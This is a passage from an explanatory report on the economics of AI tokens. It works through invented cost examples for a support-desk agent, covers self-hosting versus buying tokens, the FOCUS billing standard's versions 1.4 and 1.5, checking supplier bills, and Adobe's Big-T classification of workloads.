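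A company could try both today, but it would struggle to collect the numbers. Storment writes that AI costs turn up in cloud bills, software renewals, professional services, capital spending on hardware, and tools that employees use without approval. IDC's *The Token Is the New Budget Line* (2026) reports that only one chief executive in five has given AI costs their own budget line. Without an agreed list of components, two companies with identical systems could also report very different costs if only one counts its engineers.

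### The components and how they vary

The invented support desk handles 100,000 tickets a month in 800,000 calls and spends $27,600 on tokens. If everything else costs $82,800, the total is $110,400. The table shows one possible breakdown. A variable cost rises and falls with the number of calls in the same month, and a fixed cost does not.

| Component | Variable | Fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
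| Model use (tokens) | $27,600 | $0 | $27,600 |
| Computing | $6,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Storage | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Databases | $2,500 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Caching | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Monitoring | $4,500 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Software subscriptions | $0 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Staff | $8,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| All components | $48,600 | $61,800 | $110,400 |

The cost of model use is what the supplier charges for tokens. It varies almost entirely with use, unless the company has committed to buy a certain amount in advance, in which case the cost is fixed up to that amount.

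Computing here means the servers that run the agent's own software. They assemble each prompt, send it to the model and carry out the actions specified in the model's output, such as looking up an order. The company can switch some of them off on a quiet night but usually keeps a minimum running. Storage, which holds documents and past conversations, grows over the years, and one slow month barely changes it.

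The desk keeps its help articles in a vector database, which finds passages by meaning rather than by matching words. The company pays to keep the database available and often pays again for each search. Another model has to convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the database can search it. Yet another model may sort the results. These small models can add their own token bills, sometimes from a different supplier.

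The caching line pays for the company's own store of earlier answers, which the software can reuse when a customer asks nearly the same question. It is separate from the cached tokens on the supplier's invoice. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* puts the achievable share of reused answers at 20% to 50% where questions are repetitive. The store costs about the same no matter how often the software uses it.

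Monitoring tools record each call so that engineers can find out why an answer was slow or wrong. Their suppliers often charge by the volume of records, and AI agents produce long records. The company pays for subscriptions, such as the helpdesk software, by the employee or by the year.

Staff is the largest cost. In the example, $40,000 pays for the engineers and managers who keep the agent working, and $8,000 pays people to check 5,000 tickets a month at $1.60 each. The cost of checking varies with volume because the company reviews one ticket in 20.

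The FinOps Foundation calls the technical parts around the model the "harness". None of its cost appears on the model supplier's invoice, so the paper recommends labelling every cloud and software charge with the name of the application it supports. A company can then add those charges to the application's token bill. The work is tedious but not difficult, and a company with a handful of applications could do it in a spreadsheet.

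A reference model will need rules for the harder accounting questions. If three applications share one database, a company has to decide how much of its cost to charge to the support desk. It also has to decide how to spread the cost of building the agent. If that took $240,000 of engineers' time, spreading it over two years adds $10,000 a month, or $0.10 a ticket, while spreading it over one year adds $0.20 a ticket. A company that runs its own model could also count the same hardware twice by listing it under both model use and computing.

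### Cost per call at different volumes

Dividing $110,400 by 800,000 calls gives $0.138 per call, four times the $0.0345 for tokens alone. Each ticket costs $1.10. The calculation has a variable part and a fixed part:

cost per call = variable cost per call + (fixed costs ÷ number of calls)

In the example these are about $0.061 and $0.077. Only the fixed part depends on how busy the desk is.

| Calls in the month | Tickets | Total cost | Tokens per call | Full cost per call | Full cost per ticket |
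|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 50,000 | $86,100 | $0.0345 | $0.215 | $1.72 |
| 800,000 | 100,000 | $110,400 | $0.0345 | $0.138 | $1.10 |
| 1,600,000 | 200,000 | $159,000 | $0.0345 | $0.099 | $0.80 |

When volume halves, each ticket costs 56% more even though the agent works as before. If the company couldn't reduce any of the $82,800, costs would rise further, to $0.24 a call and $1.93 a ticket. A manager who saw only the cost per call might blame the engineers for an increase caused by lower volume. A standard method should therefore require companies to report volume next to the unit cost, or to report the variable and fixed parts separately.

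The split also matters for decisions. One more ticket costs the company about $0.49, because the fixed costs are there anyway, so $0.49 is the right figure for deciding whether to send the agent more work. The $1.10 is closer to the right figure for deciding whether to have the agent at all. (Neither holds at any volume. A desk that doubled in size might need another engineer.)

### How much of the bill is tokens

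The example uses Apptio's figure of 25% for tokens' share of the total, so it can't serve as evidence for the claim. Apptio doesn't explain in its advertisement how it arrived at that figure.

The FinOps Foundation offers a partial check. It says the harness often accounts for 40% to 60% of what an AI feature costs in systems that use agents or search a company's documents. Tokens would then make up a similar share of the technical cost, before the company counts its licences and staff. For tokens to fall to 25% of the full cost, licences and staff would have to add between 0.6 and 1.4 times the technical cost. That is plausible for an application with a few engineers, so the two claims are compatible. But the FinOps Foundation is the Tokenomics Foundation's sister body, and its range seems to be based more on practitioners' experience than on measurement.

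Forkast, a news site, describes a banking case in which tokens were 22% of the AI cost of processing a loan. The rest went to tool calls, database searches, human review and compliance. The figure is close to Apptio's, but it is second-hand and covers one process. The total also includes review and compliance work that a bank would need in some form without AI.

Other systems would have very different shares. *Your AI Business Case Is Missing Its Biggest Cost*, a guide to modelling AI spending, describes an internal support agent that resolves 40,000 tickets a day with a single call each. On a cheap model, its tokens cost about $1,300 a month, or roughly a tenth of a cent per ticket. One engineer looking after it would probably cost ten times as much as the tokens.

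For coding tools, tokens' share of the total cost depends almost entirely on whether the company counts engineers' pay. An engineer who uses $2,000 of tokens a month and earns $200,000 a year may need little other AI infrastructure. In that case, tokens are nearly the whole cost if pay is excluded, but about a tenth if it is included. Apptio's 25% may be a fair average, but it isn't a reliable basis for a company to estimate its own total from its token bill.

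The Linux Foundation's announcement is also not entirely clear on this point. In it, the foundation acknowledges that much of the cost of AI lies outside tokens, then says that tokens "cover the entire spread of AI costs" because their use drives the other costs. In the support desk example, token use does drive some other costs, such as monitoring, but $61,800 a month would stay the same regardless of token use. If engineers halved the tokens in every call, they would save $13,800, or 12.5% of the total. The FinOps Foundation warns that companies that leave out the harness may work on reducing tokens when they could save more elsewhere.

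### What a self-produced token costs

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented hardware pays no charge per token, but each token still costs something to produce. Running AI this way is common. In the Tokenomics Foundation's September survey, 31% of respondents used AI on rented hardware, 29% on private hardware, and 32% on desktops or other local devices. The groups overlap, and the percentages don't show how much of each company's AI work runs on each type of hardware.

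In TFiR's *Open Frameworks for AI Token Visibility, Governance, and ROI*, an interview with Mike Fuller of the Tokenomics Foundation, he lists what goes into such a token. The company pays for energy, cooling and space, and for buying, maintaining and replacing the equipment. The result also depends on which hardware, model and serving software it chooses. The basic formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of hardware and power ÷ millions of useful tokens produced per hour

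In an invented example, a server with eight graphics processors, or GPUs, costs $350,400 and lasts four years. The purchase price comes to $10 an hour when spread over every hour of those years. The server draws 10 kilowatts, cooling and other losses add 25%, and electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt hour, so power costs $1.50 an hour. Space, networking and repairs add $2.50, for a total of $14 an hour. At full load the server processes 40 million tokens an hour, input and output combined.

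| Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 million | $0.35 |
| 50% | 20 million | $0.70 |
| 25% | 10 million | $1.40 |
| 5% | 2 million | $7.00 |

Utilisation, the share of the server's capacity that the company uses, matters so much because the server costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. An idle server draws less power, but power is only 11% of the hourly cost here. Tensordyne's *Token Economics Calculator*, an online tool from a maker of AI hardware, also takes utilisation as an input, along with the cost of capital, which the example leaves out.

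Cooling makes much less difference to the cost of this server. Storment says that older air-cooled buildings use at least 1.5 times as much power as their computers need, while modern liquid-cooled ones use close to 1.1 times. Moving the example server from an older building to a modern one would save $0.48 an hour, about 3% of its cost. The saving matters more to operators of the largest data centres, where Storment says power is the scarcest input.

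Only some of the server's output counts as "useful" in the formula. Storment uses the term "goodput" for output that arrives fast enough to meet an agreed standard. A company should also exclude tokens from failed attempts. If a fifth of the output at 50% utilisation was too slow or wasted, the cost would rise from $0.70 to about $0.88 per million useful tokens.

Storment also points out that a model's cost per token can vary widely with the hardware, serving software and numerical precision used to run it. Lower precision lets a server produce more tokens for the same power but can make the answers worse. Two companies could therefore run the same open-weight model and correctly report different costs.

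### Whether the support desk should run its own model

The support desk uses 16.8 billion tokens a month and pays its supplier an average of $1.64 per million. Suppose an open-weight model could do the work equally well. The desk is open 12 hours a day on weekdays, about 260 hours a month, so it uses about 65 million tokens an hour and would need two servers. They would run at 81% of capacity while the desk is open but average only 29% over the whole month, because they would stand idle at night and at weekends.

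Two servers cost $20,440 a month, less than the $27,600 token bill, but engineers have to run them. If that takes $20,000 of their time a month, the total is $40,440 and the company loses money by switching. A company with ten such desks might need 20 servers and twice the engineering time, for $244,400 a month against a token bill of $276,000, and would save money by switching. This fits the FinOps Foundation's view that self-hosting most often pays at scale, or where data rules prohibit using an outside supplier.

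Falling token prices make buying servers riskier. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, based on figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Part of that fall may have come from customers moving to cheaper models. If the desk's token bill fell by the same 41%, to about $16,300, the two servers would cost more than the tokens even without staff costs, and the company would still own them. Fuller told TFiR that companies should be careful not to move too far towards running their own models and end up with worse AI and more equipment to manage.

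Companies that don't own servers can also pay for idle capacity, because some suppliers charge for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it. According to the FinOps Foundation, a customer commonly has to use 50% to 80% of what it reserves before reserving is cheaper than paying by the token. For some of the most capable models, reserved capacity costs more per token even at full use, so the customer is paying for speed and reliability.

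### The claim of 5% utilisation

Gil's company, Cast AI, reports average utilisation of 5%. At that level, the example server's tokens would cost $7 per million, about ten times the average price in Ramp's data.

Cast AI measured utilisation directly, which is better than asking companies to estimate it. Its report draws on tens of thousands of server clusters on the three largest cloud services, all managed with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system. The GPU data run to April 2026, and Cast AI collected them before customers switched on its automation, so the product's effect doesn't distort them.

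The 5% doesn't necessarily apply to every company that runs a language model. The clusters belong to companies that had already gone to a seller of cost-cutting software, which may waste more than most. Their GPUs may also train models, run tests or analyse images, which need not produce tokens. Many small, idle clusters can also pull down an average. One organisation in the report kept a cluster of 136 high-end GPUs at 49%.

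The general finding of low utilisation is easier to believe. Cast AI saw use swing widely during the day, which suggests that companies buy enough capacity for their busiest hours. Gil says companies also hold on to GPUs they don't need because they fear they won't get them back. The support desk's servers average only 29% utilisation over a month, although they are busy whenever the desk is open, and a cautious company might well have bought a third server, which would lower the figure further.

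Companies can reduce what they spend on idle hardware. Cast AI reports that ALLEN Digital, an online education company, had been paying around the clock for GPUs that received only occasional requests. ALLEN Digital put seven models on shared GPUs, chose smaller servers, and moved half its live work to cheaper capacity that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. Its costs fell by more than 70% from those of its previous Amazon service, and response times held steady. This is a vendor's success story, but the method is ordinary and other companies could copy it.

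In his launch statement, Gil concluded from the 5% figure that most of a token's cost comes from idle hardware. This could be true for a company that runs its own lightly used servers. It doesn't follow for tokens bought from a supplier, and 96% of the foundation's survey respondents buy from model providers. A large supplier can use its hardware more evenly by pooling customers who are busy at different hours, and its price already includes any remaining idle time.

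### Calls, tokens or finished work

The foundation uses the call as its unit, whereas NVIDIA's *Shifting AI Infrastructure Reporting* (2026) argues that companies should report the cost per million tokens to their boards instead of the cost of each GPU. This makes sense for a company that operates its own hardware, because the figure reflects utilisation as well as the price of the equipment. NVIDIA also benefits from this measure, because it sells chips that produce more tokens per hour. The figure is less helpful to the support desk's manager, who could halve the cost per token and still spend more on each customer.

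A full cost per call is an improvement because it includes the harness and the staff, but calls also vary. One may use a small model to sort an email, and another may use a large one to read a contract. The Linux Foundation also hasn't said exactly what it counts as a call. The FinOps Foundation's paper uses the word for a single use of a model. But an agent sold as a complete service might accept one request per ticket and make eight model calls that the customer doesn't see. If each request counted as one call, the support desk's cost per call would be $1.10 instead of $0.138 for the same work.

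The cost per call can also rise while the cost of the work falls, or vice versa. The table shows two changes to the support desk, assuming that they affect only the token bill.

| Version of the agent | Calls per ticket | Total cost | Cost per call | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 8 | $110,400 | $0.138 | $1.10 |
| More and smaller steps | 12 | $118,800 | $0.099 | $1.19 |
| Stored answers replace a quarter of calls | 6 | $103,500 | $0.173 | $1.04 |

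In the version with more steps, each call uses only $0.030 of tokens and the fixed costs are spread over more calls, so the cost per call falls 28% while the cost per ticket rises 8%. Reusing stored answers lowers the cost per ticket but raises the cost per call, because fewer calls share the fixed costs. If the company rewarded its engineers for a low cost per call, they would choose the version with more steps, even though it costs more per ticket.

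According to a report from QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, cited by Forkast, 60% of spending on agents goes on checking and correcting their output, not on the initial call. If that is roughly right, the number of extra calls an agent needs may affect the cost of a task more than the price of any single call does.

The cost per ticket has a weakness of its own, since it treats a solved ticket and a failed one alike. The FinOps Foundation suggests a cost per successful outcome, which divides the whole cost, including failed attempts, by the number of results that are good enough. Fuller likewise told TFiR that companies should move on from the visible costs to the cost per outcome. All these units fit together:

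cost per solved ticket = cost per call × calls per ticket ÷ share of tickets solved

If the agent solves 70% of its tickets, each solved ticket costs $0.138 × 8 ÷ 0.7, or $1.58. Switching to a model at half the price would cut the token bill to $13,800 and the cost per call by an eighth, to $0.121. But if the cheaper model solves only 60% of tickets, the company is worse off, because each solved ticket costs $1.61 and the desk's human staff have another 10,000 tickets to deal with.

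Cost per call is useful, though it isn't enough on its own to work out a return. Engineers can see it within minutes, while a customer with an unsolved problem may not write back for a week. It also helps engineers plan capacity and notice when a cache has stopped working.

Gil's complaint that the industry is standardising the meter and ignoring production and results therefore has some force, though the roadmap covers both. The full-cost model is supposed to include the hardware behind a token, and another item to relate spending to outcomes. Cast AI's *What Is Tokenomics* (2026), written in June just after Storment announced the foundation, describes the field as production, consumption and value. Fuller makes a point similar to Gil's when he compares tokens to kilowatt hours, since the economics of electricity involves more than reading meters.

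The objection applies better to the order of the work, because the foundation has started with token consumption, the subject of both Big-T and the planned billing fields. The gap on the production side mainly affects companies with their own hardware, and they can start with the formula and their own records. Results matter to every company, and the foundation could fill part of the gap in measuring them by requiring anyone who reports a cost per call to also report the calls per finished task and the share of tasks finished. Companies would still need to agree on when a task counts as finished, which is much harder than counting calls.

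## A common format for AI billing data

The support desk buys all its tokens from one supplier, so its $27,600 bill is easy to find. A company with several suppliers has to combine their records to work out what a task costs, and each supplier lays them out differently. FOCUS, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, provides a shared layout for these records, and the Tokenomics Foundation plans to use it for token cost data.

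### Two records of the same day's work

A billing record is a line in a data file that shows what an account used in a given period and what the supplier charged for it. Suppliers call each separately priced item a SKU, short for stock-keeping unit. A language model's fresh input, cached input and output are usually separate SKUs.

The names in these files are hard to understand outside the company that chose them. A sample record in Anthropic's technical documentation gives the token type as "cache_creation.ephemeral_1h_input_tokens", meaning input that the customer stored in the cache for an hour. Companies also use different units and counting methods.

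Suppose the company behind the support desk tries out two suppliers by running the same day's work through each. Both sell an invented model called Larch 2 at the same price. Supplier A built the model, and Supplier B is a cloud company that resells it. The day has 40,000 calls, a twentieth of the desk's month. The two files might look like this:

| Supplier | Item | Quantity | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
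| A | larch-2, input_uncached | 200,000,000 | 600.00 |
| A | larch-2, cache_read | 600,000,000 | 180.00 |
| A | larch-2, output | 40,000,000 | 600.00 |
| B | LR2-PROMPT-1K | 800,000 | 240,000 |
| B | LR2-CACHE-REBATE-1K | 600,000 | −162,000 |
| B | LR2-GEN-1K | 40,000 | 60,000 |

Supplier A counts single tokens and charges in dollars, while Supplier B counts tokens in thousands and charges in credits worth one cent each. B also bills all input at the full price, then refunds most of the price of the cached part. Because the cached tokens appear on both the charge and refund lines, adding up B's quantities would give 1.44 billion tokens, although the desk used 840 million.

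After conversion to FOCUS, the main columns would look like this:

| Supplier | Model | TokenDirection | TokenCacheAction | ConsumedQuantity | BilledCost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Larch 2 | Input | Uncached | 200,000,000 | $600 |
| A | Larch 2 | Input | Read | 600,000,000 | $180 |
| A | Larch 2 | Output | Uncached | 40,000,000 | $600 |
| B | Larch 2 | Input | Uncached | 200,000,000 | $600 |
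| B | Larch 2 | Input | Read | 600,000,000 | $180 |
| B | Larch 2 | Output | Uncached | 40,000,000 | $600 |

The common format makes it easier to see that both suppliers charged $1,380 for the same tokens. A single query can also show that 75% of the input came from the cache. If the cache fails, the "Read" rows shrink and the "Uncached" rows grow, whereas more customers would make both grow.

FOCUS has had columns for the quantity, unit and cost of tokens since version 1.0. The labels for the model, the direction and the cache are part of version 1.5. (Strictly, they are entries inside a column called SKU Price Details, not columns of their own.)

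Whoever converts B's billing data also has to know that the rebate line repeats tokens from the line above. B's staff already know this, but a customer has to work it out, and may have to again whenever B changes its meters. This is the main reason for wanting suppliers to produce the FOCUS file themselves, although a customer or a software vendor can also do the conversion.

### What version 1.4 added

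The FOCUS Steering Committee ratified version 1.4 in June 2026, adding 47 columns and two datasets (separate tables that accompany the main cost and usage table). In *Introducing FOCUS 1.4*, Alpay and Cowsert (2026) present the release mainly as a way to link usage records to invoices. None of the additions they describe is specific to tokens, but several help with AI bills.

The first new dataset, Invoice Detail, lists the lines of an invoice, including taxes, due dates and purchase order numbers. It also includes identifiers that match the invoice lines to usage records. The second, Billing Period, covers the periods the charges belong to. New rules also govern how suppliers deliver their data and correct past errors.

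Invoice Detail would be useful to OpenAI's large customers. OpenAI stopped putting detailed API costs on their invoices on April 1, 2026, and directs them to a downloadable file instead, according to its *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard*. To check an invoice, a customer has to export the cost data for the same organisation and dates and compare the two.

Seventeen of the new columns describe commitments to buy in advance, which matter more now that large AI customers often commit to a quantity of tokens. These columns cover terms including the payment schedule, the discount, and whether the customer promised to use a certain quantity or spend a certain amount of money.

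Version 1.4 also changed how prepaid costs appear. Suppose the support desk prepays $360,000 for a year of tokens and uses $27,600 worth a month, or $331,200 over the year. The billed cost column shows $360,000 when the company pays. The effective cost column spreads that money over the usage it paid for, but the two columns must have the same total for the year, so the $28,800 of unused tokens still counts as a cost. Alpay and Cowsert explain that before 1.4, each supplier's data followed its own rules for prepayments, and a company that added the data together could count some costs twice.

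### The token labels in version 1.5

The Steering Committee planned to ratify version 1.5 on December 3, 2026, with a public announcement later in the month. The FinOps Foundation's *What’s coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not* describes the draft as it stood in October. These are the main proposed fields for AI:

| Proposed field | What it records |
|---|---|
| ModelDeveloper | The company that built the model |
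| ModelFamily, ModelVersion | The model's name and version, as its developer defines them |
| ModelId | The model's name as it appears on the bill |
| TokenDirection | Input or output |
| TokenCacheAction | Uncached, read, write or other |
| PrincipalId | The user, service account or other identity behind the charge |
| CredentialId | The API key or session behind the charge |
| RequesterDetails | Further details of the two, such as a display name or email address |

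Two changes to pricing data accompany these fields. Suppliers will be able to state prices in their own credits next to the cost in ordinary money. The older rules allowed such credits but also required every amount to have an official currency code, and suppliers' credits don't have one.

The other change is the SKU Price dataset, a price list that suppliers would publish separately from usage data. A company could use it to estimate the cost of a job before running it, or to check that it was paying its negotiated rate. In October the dataset was still in final review, and anything members had not approved by October 8 would move to the next release.

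The working group recommends the six labels for models and tokens but does not require them. A supplier could leave them all out and still comply with version 1.5, so buyers who want them should ask for them by name. However, a supplier must include the three fields about the requester if they apply to how its billing system works.

FOCUS 1.5 has no label for some important price differences. If a supplier meters reasoning tokens separately, they count as output. When the support desk's engineers switched on a reasoning mode, output rose from 0.8 billion tokens a month to 3.2 billion. A FOCUS file would show that increase, but not whether the agent was writing longer replies to customers or reasoning more before it replied.

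The draft also has no standard label for prices that depend on the length of the prompt, such as those of Claude Haiku 5.5. The working group received requests to cover these prices, cheaper overnight batches, reserved capacity, and the type of input (text, images, audio or video), but took up none of them for version 1.5.

Suppliers' own files can therefore contain more detail than the shared format. Anthropic's sample record has fields for the length of the prompt and the tier of service. It also distinguishes text cached for an hour from text cached for five minutes, but FOCUS would label both "Write". A company such as Uber, which switched from one cache duration to the other to save money, would want to see them separately.

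A supplier can add its own columns to a FOCUS file, as AWS does in an export called "FOCUS with AWS columns". This keeps the detail, but only people who know that supplier's columns can use it.

### Seats, credits and bundles

A FOCUS file can be no more detailed than the supplier's records. The invented company on a flat plan gets the same billing record, 200 seats and $20,000, in the months before and after its employees triple their use. Both records are accurate because the company bought seats rather than usage.

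The same problem affects software that includes AI as one feature among many. The vendor chooses the model and pays for the tokens, and the customer receives an ordinary software invoice. Companies that resell many models through one connection can also obscure usage. The FinOps Foundation notes that a single invoice or a balance of prepaid credits may not show which models caused the cost.

Some customers estimate the missing costs by multiplying their token use by list prices. Speakeasy, whose dashboard tracks companies' AI use, labels the result an estimate unless an administrator has declared that every account is metered. An employee on a flat plan may use $500 worth of tokens at list prices while the company pays $100. The $500 figure is useful for deciding whether to move to a metered plan, but the correct cost for calculating ROI is the $100.

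Credits are easier to handle because the supplier has to count something to deduct them. Until August 2026, the usage report for GitHub's coding assistant Copilot showed how many credits a customer had spent but not the tokens behind them. The report now lists input, output, cache reads and cache writes for each model (GitHub, *Per-model token breakdown in the usage report*, 2026). OpenAI lets administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise break down credits by user, product and model. Both companies made these changes before FOCUS had any labels for tokens, which suggests that disclosure depends mainly on whether a supplier wants to show the data.

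### Pairing the bill with usage logs

Even a perfect token bill would explain little about the support desk, because its agent uses one API key for everything, and PrincipalId and CredentialId would be the same on every line. According to the 1.5 draft, neither field shows who benefits from a charge, because a shared system can act for people who never appear in the billing data.

Billing every call separately, with a description attached, could fix this, but it would increase the desk's monthly bill from 60 lines to 2.4 million. The shorter bill has one line for each of the three kinds of token on each of the desk's 20 busy days, while the longer one has three lines for every call.

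SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) is an interview from an event where the outlet was a paid media partner. In it, Shawn Alpay, the FinOps Foundation's director of data engineering, said of handling so much data, "It's a non-zero cost just to tell the story," and added that it might be a noticeable part of the total. He wanted customers to be able to choose how much detail they receive. The working group later postponed such an option, so it is not in FOCUS 1.5.

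Fuller also told TFiR that this level of detail would greatly increase the volume of billing data. He proposes keeping the bill fairly short and pairing it with usage logs, which a company's own software records as it runs. The logs should name the team, application and type of operation. The bill supplies the prices and official totals, and the company uses the logs to divide the totals.

For the support desk's $1,380 day, the logs might divide the tokens like this:

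| Operation | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up orders and policies | 50 million | 300 million | 5 million | $315 |
| Drafting replies | 100 million | 200 million | 30 million | $810 |
| Checking replies | 50 million | 100 million | 5 million | $255 |
| Whole day | 200 million | 600 million | 40 million | $1,380 |

Looking up information uses the most tokens but accounts for less than a quarter of the cost. Engineers who want to save money should start with the drafting, but they could not have learned this from the bill or a raw token count.

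A company can collect these logs through a gateway, software that sits between its applications and the models and records the application, user and cost centre for each call. FinOps Weekly's *Changing of the FinOps Guard* points out that gateways slow each request a little and need maintenance. Some suppliers also offer logs of each request, but the customer has to switch them on and multiply the token counts by the right prices.

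A small company may not need any of this. If each application has its own API key and a named owner, the supplier's ordinary reports already show roughly how the bill divides between applications. OpenAI lets customers assign keys to projects, and Anthropic reports usage by workspace. Gateways become worthwhile when several teams share an application or the company uses several suppliers. They don't help with most seat-based products, because the vendor makes the calls and the customer can't label them.

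The FOCUS working group has not yet decided how to connect its format with usage logs. In June it was considering a new dataset of its own or a link to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. The link looks better for customers, since many engineering teams already use OpenTelemetry and would otherwise have to record the same data twice.

### Checking the supplier's count

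A company with its own logs can compare them with the bill, and the two may not match. Priceline's Chris Reed has reported such discrepancies but has not said publicly how large they were or what caused them. One buyer's account is weak evidence that suppliers overcharge, particularly because discrepancies can have several innocent explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the two sides count different things. Speakeasy found that some AI tools include cache reads in their token totals, while others give no total, so it calculates its own without cache reads. The support desk uses 4.8 billion tokens a month without cache reads and 16.8 billion with them. A shared format should settle such disputes, because the draft of version 1.5 requires each cached token to appear on only one line.

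Other differences come from calls that bypass the gateway, failed requests that the company's software retried, or suppliers that start the day in another time zone. A company can investigate these with a detailed bill and good logs, but this is harder if the supplier's own reports don't match each other. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* warns Claude Enterprise customers that they can't reconcile the usage data with the cost data because the two cover different usage.

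FOCUS lets a customer check that quantity times price equals cost, that the price matches the contract, and that the lines add up to the invoice. These checks don't prove that the quantity is right. The specification comes with a program, the FOCUS Validator, that tests whether a file follows the rules, but a file could pass even if the supplier counted every token twice.

Gateway logs are also a weaker check than they appear, because a gateway often copies the token count that the supplier returns with each answer. If that count is wrong, the log and the bill will both be wrong. To count tokens independently, the customer needs the full text and the supplier's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The customer can't do this for reasoning that the supplier bills for but never shows.

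A company could still run a partial test by setting up a new API key, sending 1,000 calls of known content through it, and checking whether exactly those calls appear on the bill. This would catch duplicated calls and charges to the wrong account, but not errors in the count of hidden reasoning tokens. To check that count, the company would need to negotiate a contract that lets an auditor inspect the supplier's meter.

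A correct token count can also mislead, because tokenizers differ. Suppose one supplier charges $3.00 per million input tokens and another charges $2.50, but the second splits English text into 42% more tokens, the increase Willison measured between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Text that costs $3.00 at the first supplier would cost $3.55 at the second. The second supplier would look 17% cheaper in a FOCUS file but charge 18% more for the same documents. Buyers should compare suppliers by running the same work through both, as the support desk did, and checking its cost on each bill.

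### Which suppliers export FOCUS data, and why

The FinOps Foundation's *Get Started with FOCUS™ Datasets* listed 13 suppliers in August 2026, with the latest version that each supports:

| Version | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | Databricks, Vercel |
| 1.2 | AWS, Google Cloud, Grafana Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Nebius, Oracle Cloud, Redis |
| 1.0 | Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, OVHcloud, Tencent Cloud |

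None had moved to version 1.4 two months after its ratification. The list is incomplete. It omits Coralogix, whose *FOCUS data usage export* describes a file in version 1.3. An export may also lack some features of the version it follows. Nebius' *Usage data conformance with FOCUS* says its export follows version 1.2 but lists gaps, such as no support for capacity reservations.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and their documentation describes exports in their own formats. Customers can get some FOCUS data on the same models by buying them through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock. Several cloud companies already report tokens in FOCUS files, with a separate SKU for each price but without the new labels.

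The cloud companies' adoption of FOCUS is the best available guide to how long the AI labs might take. The project began in 2023, and AWS joined the FinOps Foundation that year. Gregorio, Fuller and Martin (2024) reported in *Clouds announce FOCUS support and GenAI tools at FinOps X* that AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud all launched support for version 1.0 in late June 2024, around the time of the FinOps X conference. Oracle had done so just before. The largest clouds therefore added support within 18 months of the project's start.

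Later versions have spread more slowly. The committee ratified version 1.2 in May 2025, and the four clouds publicly backed it within days, according to CIO Dive. In August 2026 the clouds were still on 1.2, although 1.3 had been available since December 2025. If they take a year or more to adopt 1.5, its token labels will not reach most customers before 2028.

Storment credits pressure from customers, which is plausible, but he leads the organisation that campaigned for the format. An outside account from S&P Global (2024) gives him some support. It described the large clouds in August 2024 as hedging by backing FOCUS while still improving their own tools, and said suppliers would need evidence that customers were using the format. Rivalry probably helped too, because a cloud company that stayed out would have been conspicuous when its competitors all announced support in the same week.

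S&P Global also urged customers to press two data companies, Snowflake and Databricks. Two years later, Databricks supports a newer version of the format than AWS does. Snowflake is not on the August list, though the FinOps Foundation says Snowflake reports AI use in tokens and by SKU.

AI labs face some of the same pressure. About 68% of organisations that spend $100 million or more a year use FOCUS data or are experimenting with it, according to Alpay, and many of them must also be large buyers of AI. More detailed data was the most common request to AI suppliers in the Tokenomics Foundation's September survey. The labs also compete with clouds that sell the labs' models and provide better billing data. AWS asked for worked examples of AI billing in FOCUS version 1.5, as did customers such as NatWest and the UK Government Digital Service.

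But the labs have less reason to hurry. Customers choose a model mainly for what it can do, and few would give up the best one over the format of its billing data. Many developers also start paying for a model by credit card before anyone in finance can ask for better data.

The conversion should not be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's *Cost Report* already separates uncached input, cache reads, two kinds of cache writes, and output, all of which fit the draft labels. A customer could write the translation in an afternoon, so a lab could too. Large customers will have their best chance to ask a lab for this when they renew a contract, especially if they are about to commit to a year's worth of tokens.

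## Sorting workloads by token growth before choosing a model

Engineers can use Big-T, the Tokenomics Foundation's first published method, to estimate how quickly a workload's token use will grow as the job gets bigger. They do this while designing the workload, before choosing a model, whereas a billing file shows the cost only after the workload has run. For example, if a hard support ticket takes an agent twice as many steps as an easy one, it can use nearly four times as many input tokens.

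The Linux Foundation describes Big-T as a way to classify workloads before model routing, which sends each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it well enough.

### From Adobe to the Tokenomics Foundation

Big-T appears to come from the software company Adobe. Neff and Scott (2026) presented it in *Big‑T Notation*, a talk at the Enterprise AI Summit on April 10, nearly four months before the foundation's launch. Dan Neff, a cloud architect, wanted a way to discuss waste with developers without having a central team audit them. He didn't want them to use AI less. About 10% of Adobe's users account for half of its tokens, and Neff said the company would like more people like them.

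He breaks a workload's token use down into the number of requests, the number of models each request uses, and agent depth, or how many layers of agents call other agents. The number of agents can grow quickly with depth. If every agent hands parts of its job to three others, two layers involve four agents, three layers involve 13 and four layers involve 40.

Neff names three classes in the talk:

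- **Constant** and **sublinear** workloads are the cheapest. Ordinary code cuts down the material before a model sees it, so the company never pays for most of the tokens.
- **Unbounded** workloads have no natural stopping point. Neff's example is Claude, which he says can keep using tokens for 24 hours while its user does essentially nothing.

Between these extremes, he describes higher levels at which agents start to call other agents. He gives no thresholds for classifying workloads, so two engineers could reasonably classify the same one differently. He says Big-T is "just a thinking tool" with no proofs behind it.

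The evidence that the foundation's Big-T is Adobe's is good but indirect. The FinOps Foundation says the Tokenomics Foundation's "Big-T Notation" classifies unbounded patterns and covers how agent depth multiplies consumption, so the name and two of the main ideas match. Neff also told his audience that he had written a paper to go with the talk, and he asked for collaborators. Storment used two of the talk's examples in his May essay, though other people could have pointed him to both. However, the Linux Foundation's launch announcement doesn't mention Adobe, and Adobe isn't on the June list of supporters or the August list of members. The foundation may also have changed the classes since April.

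### The idea behind the name

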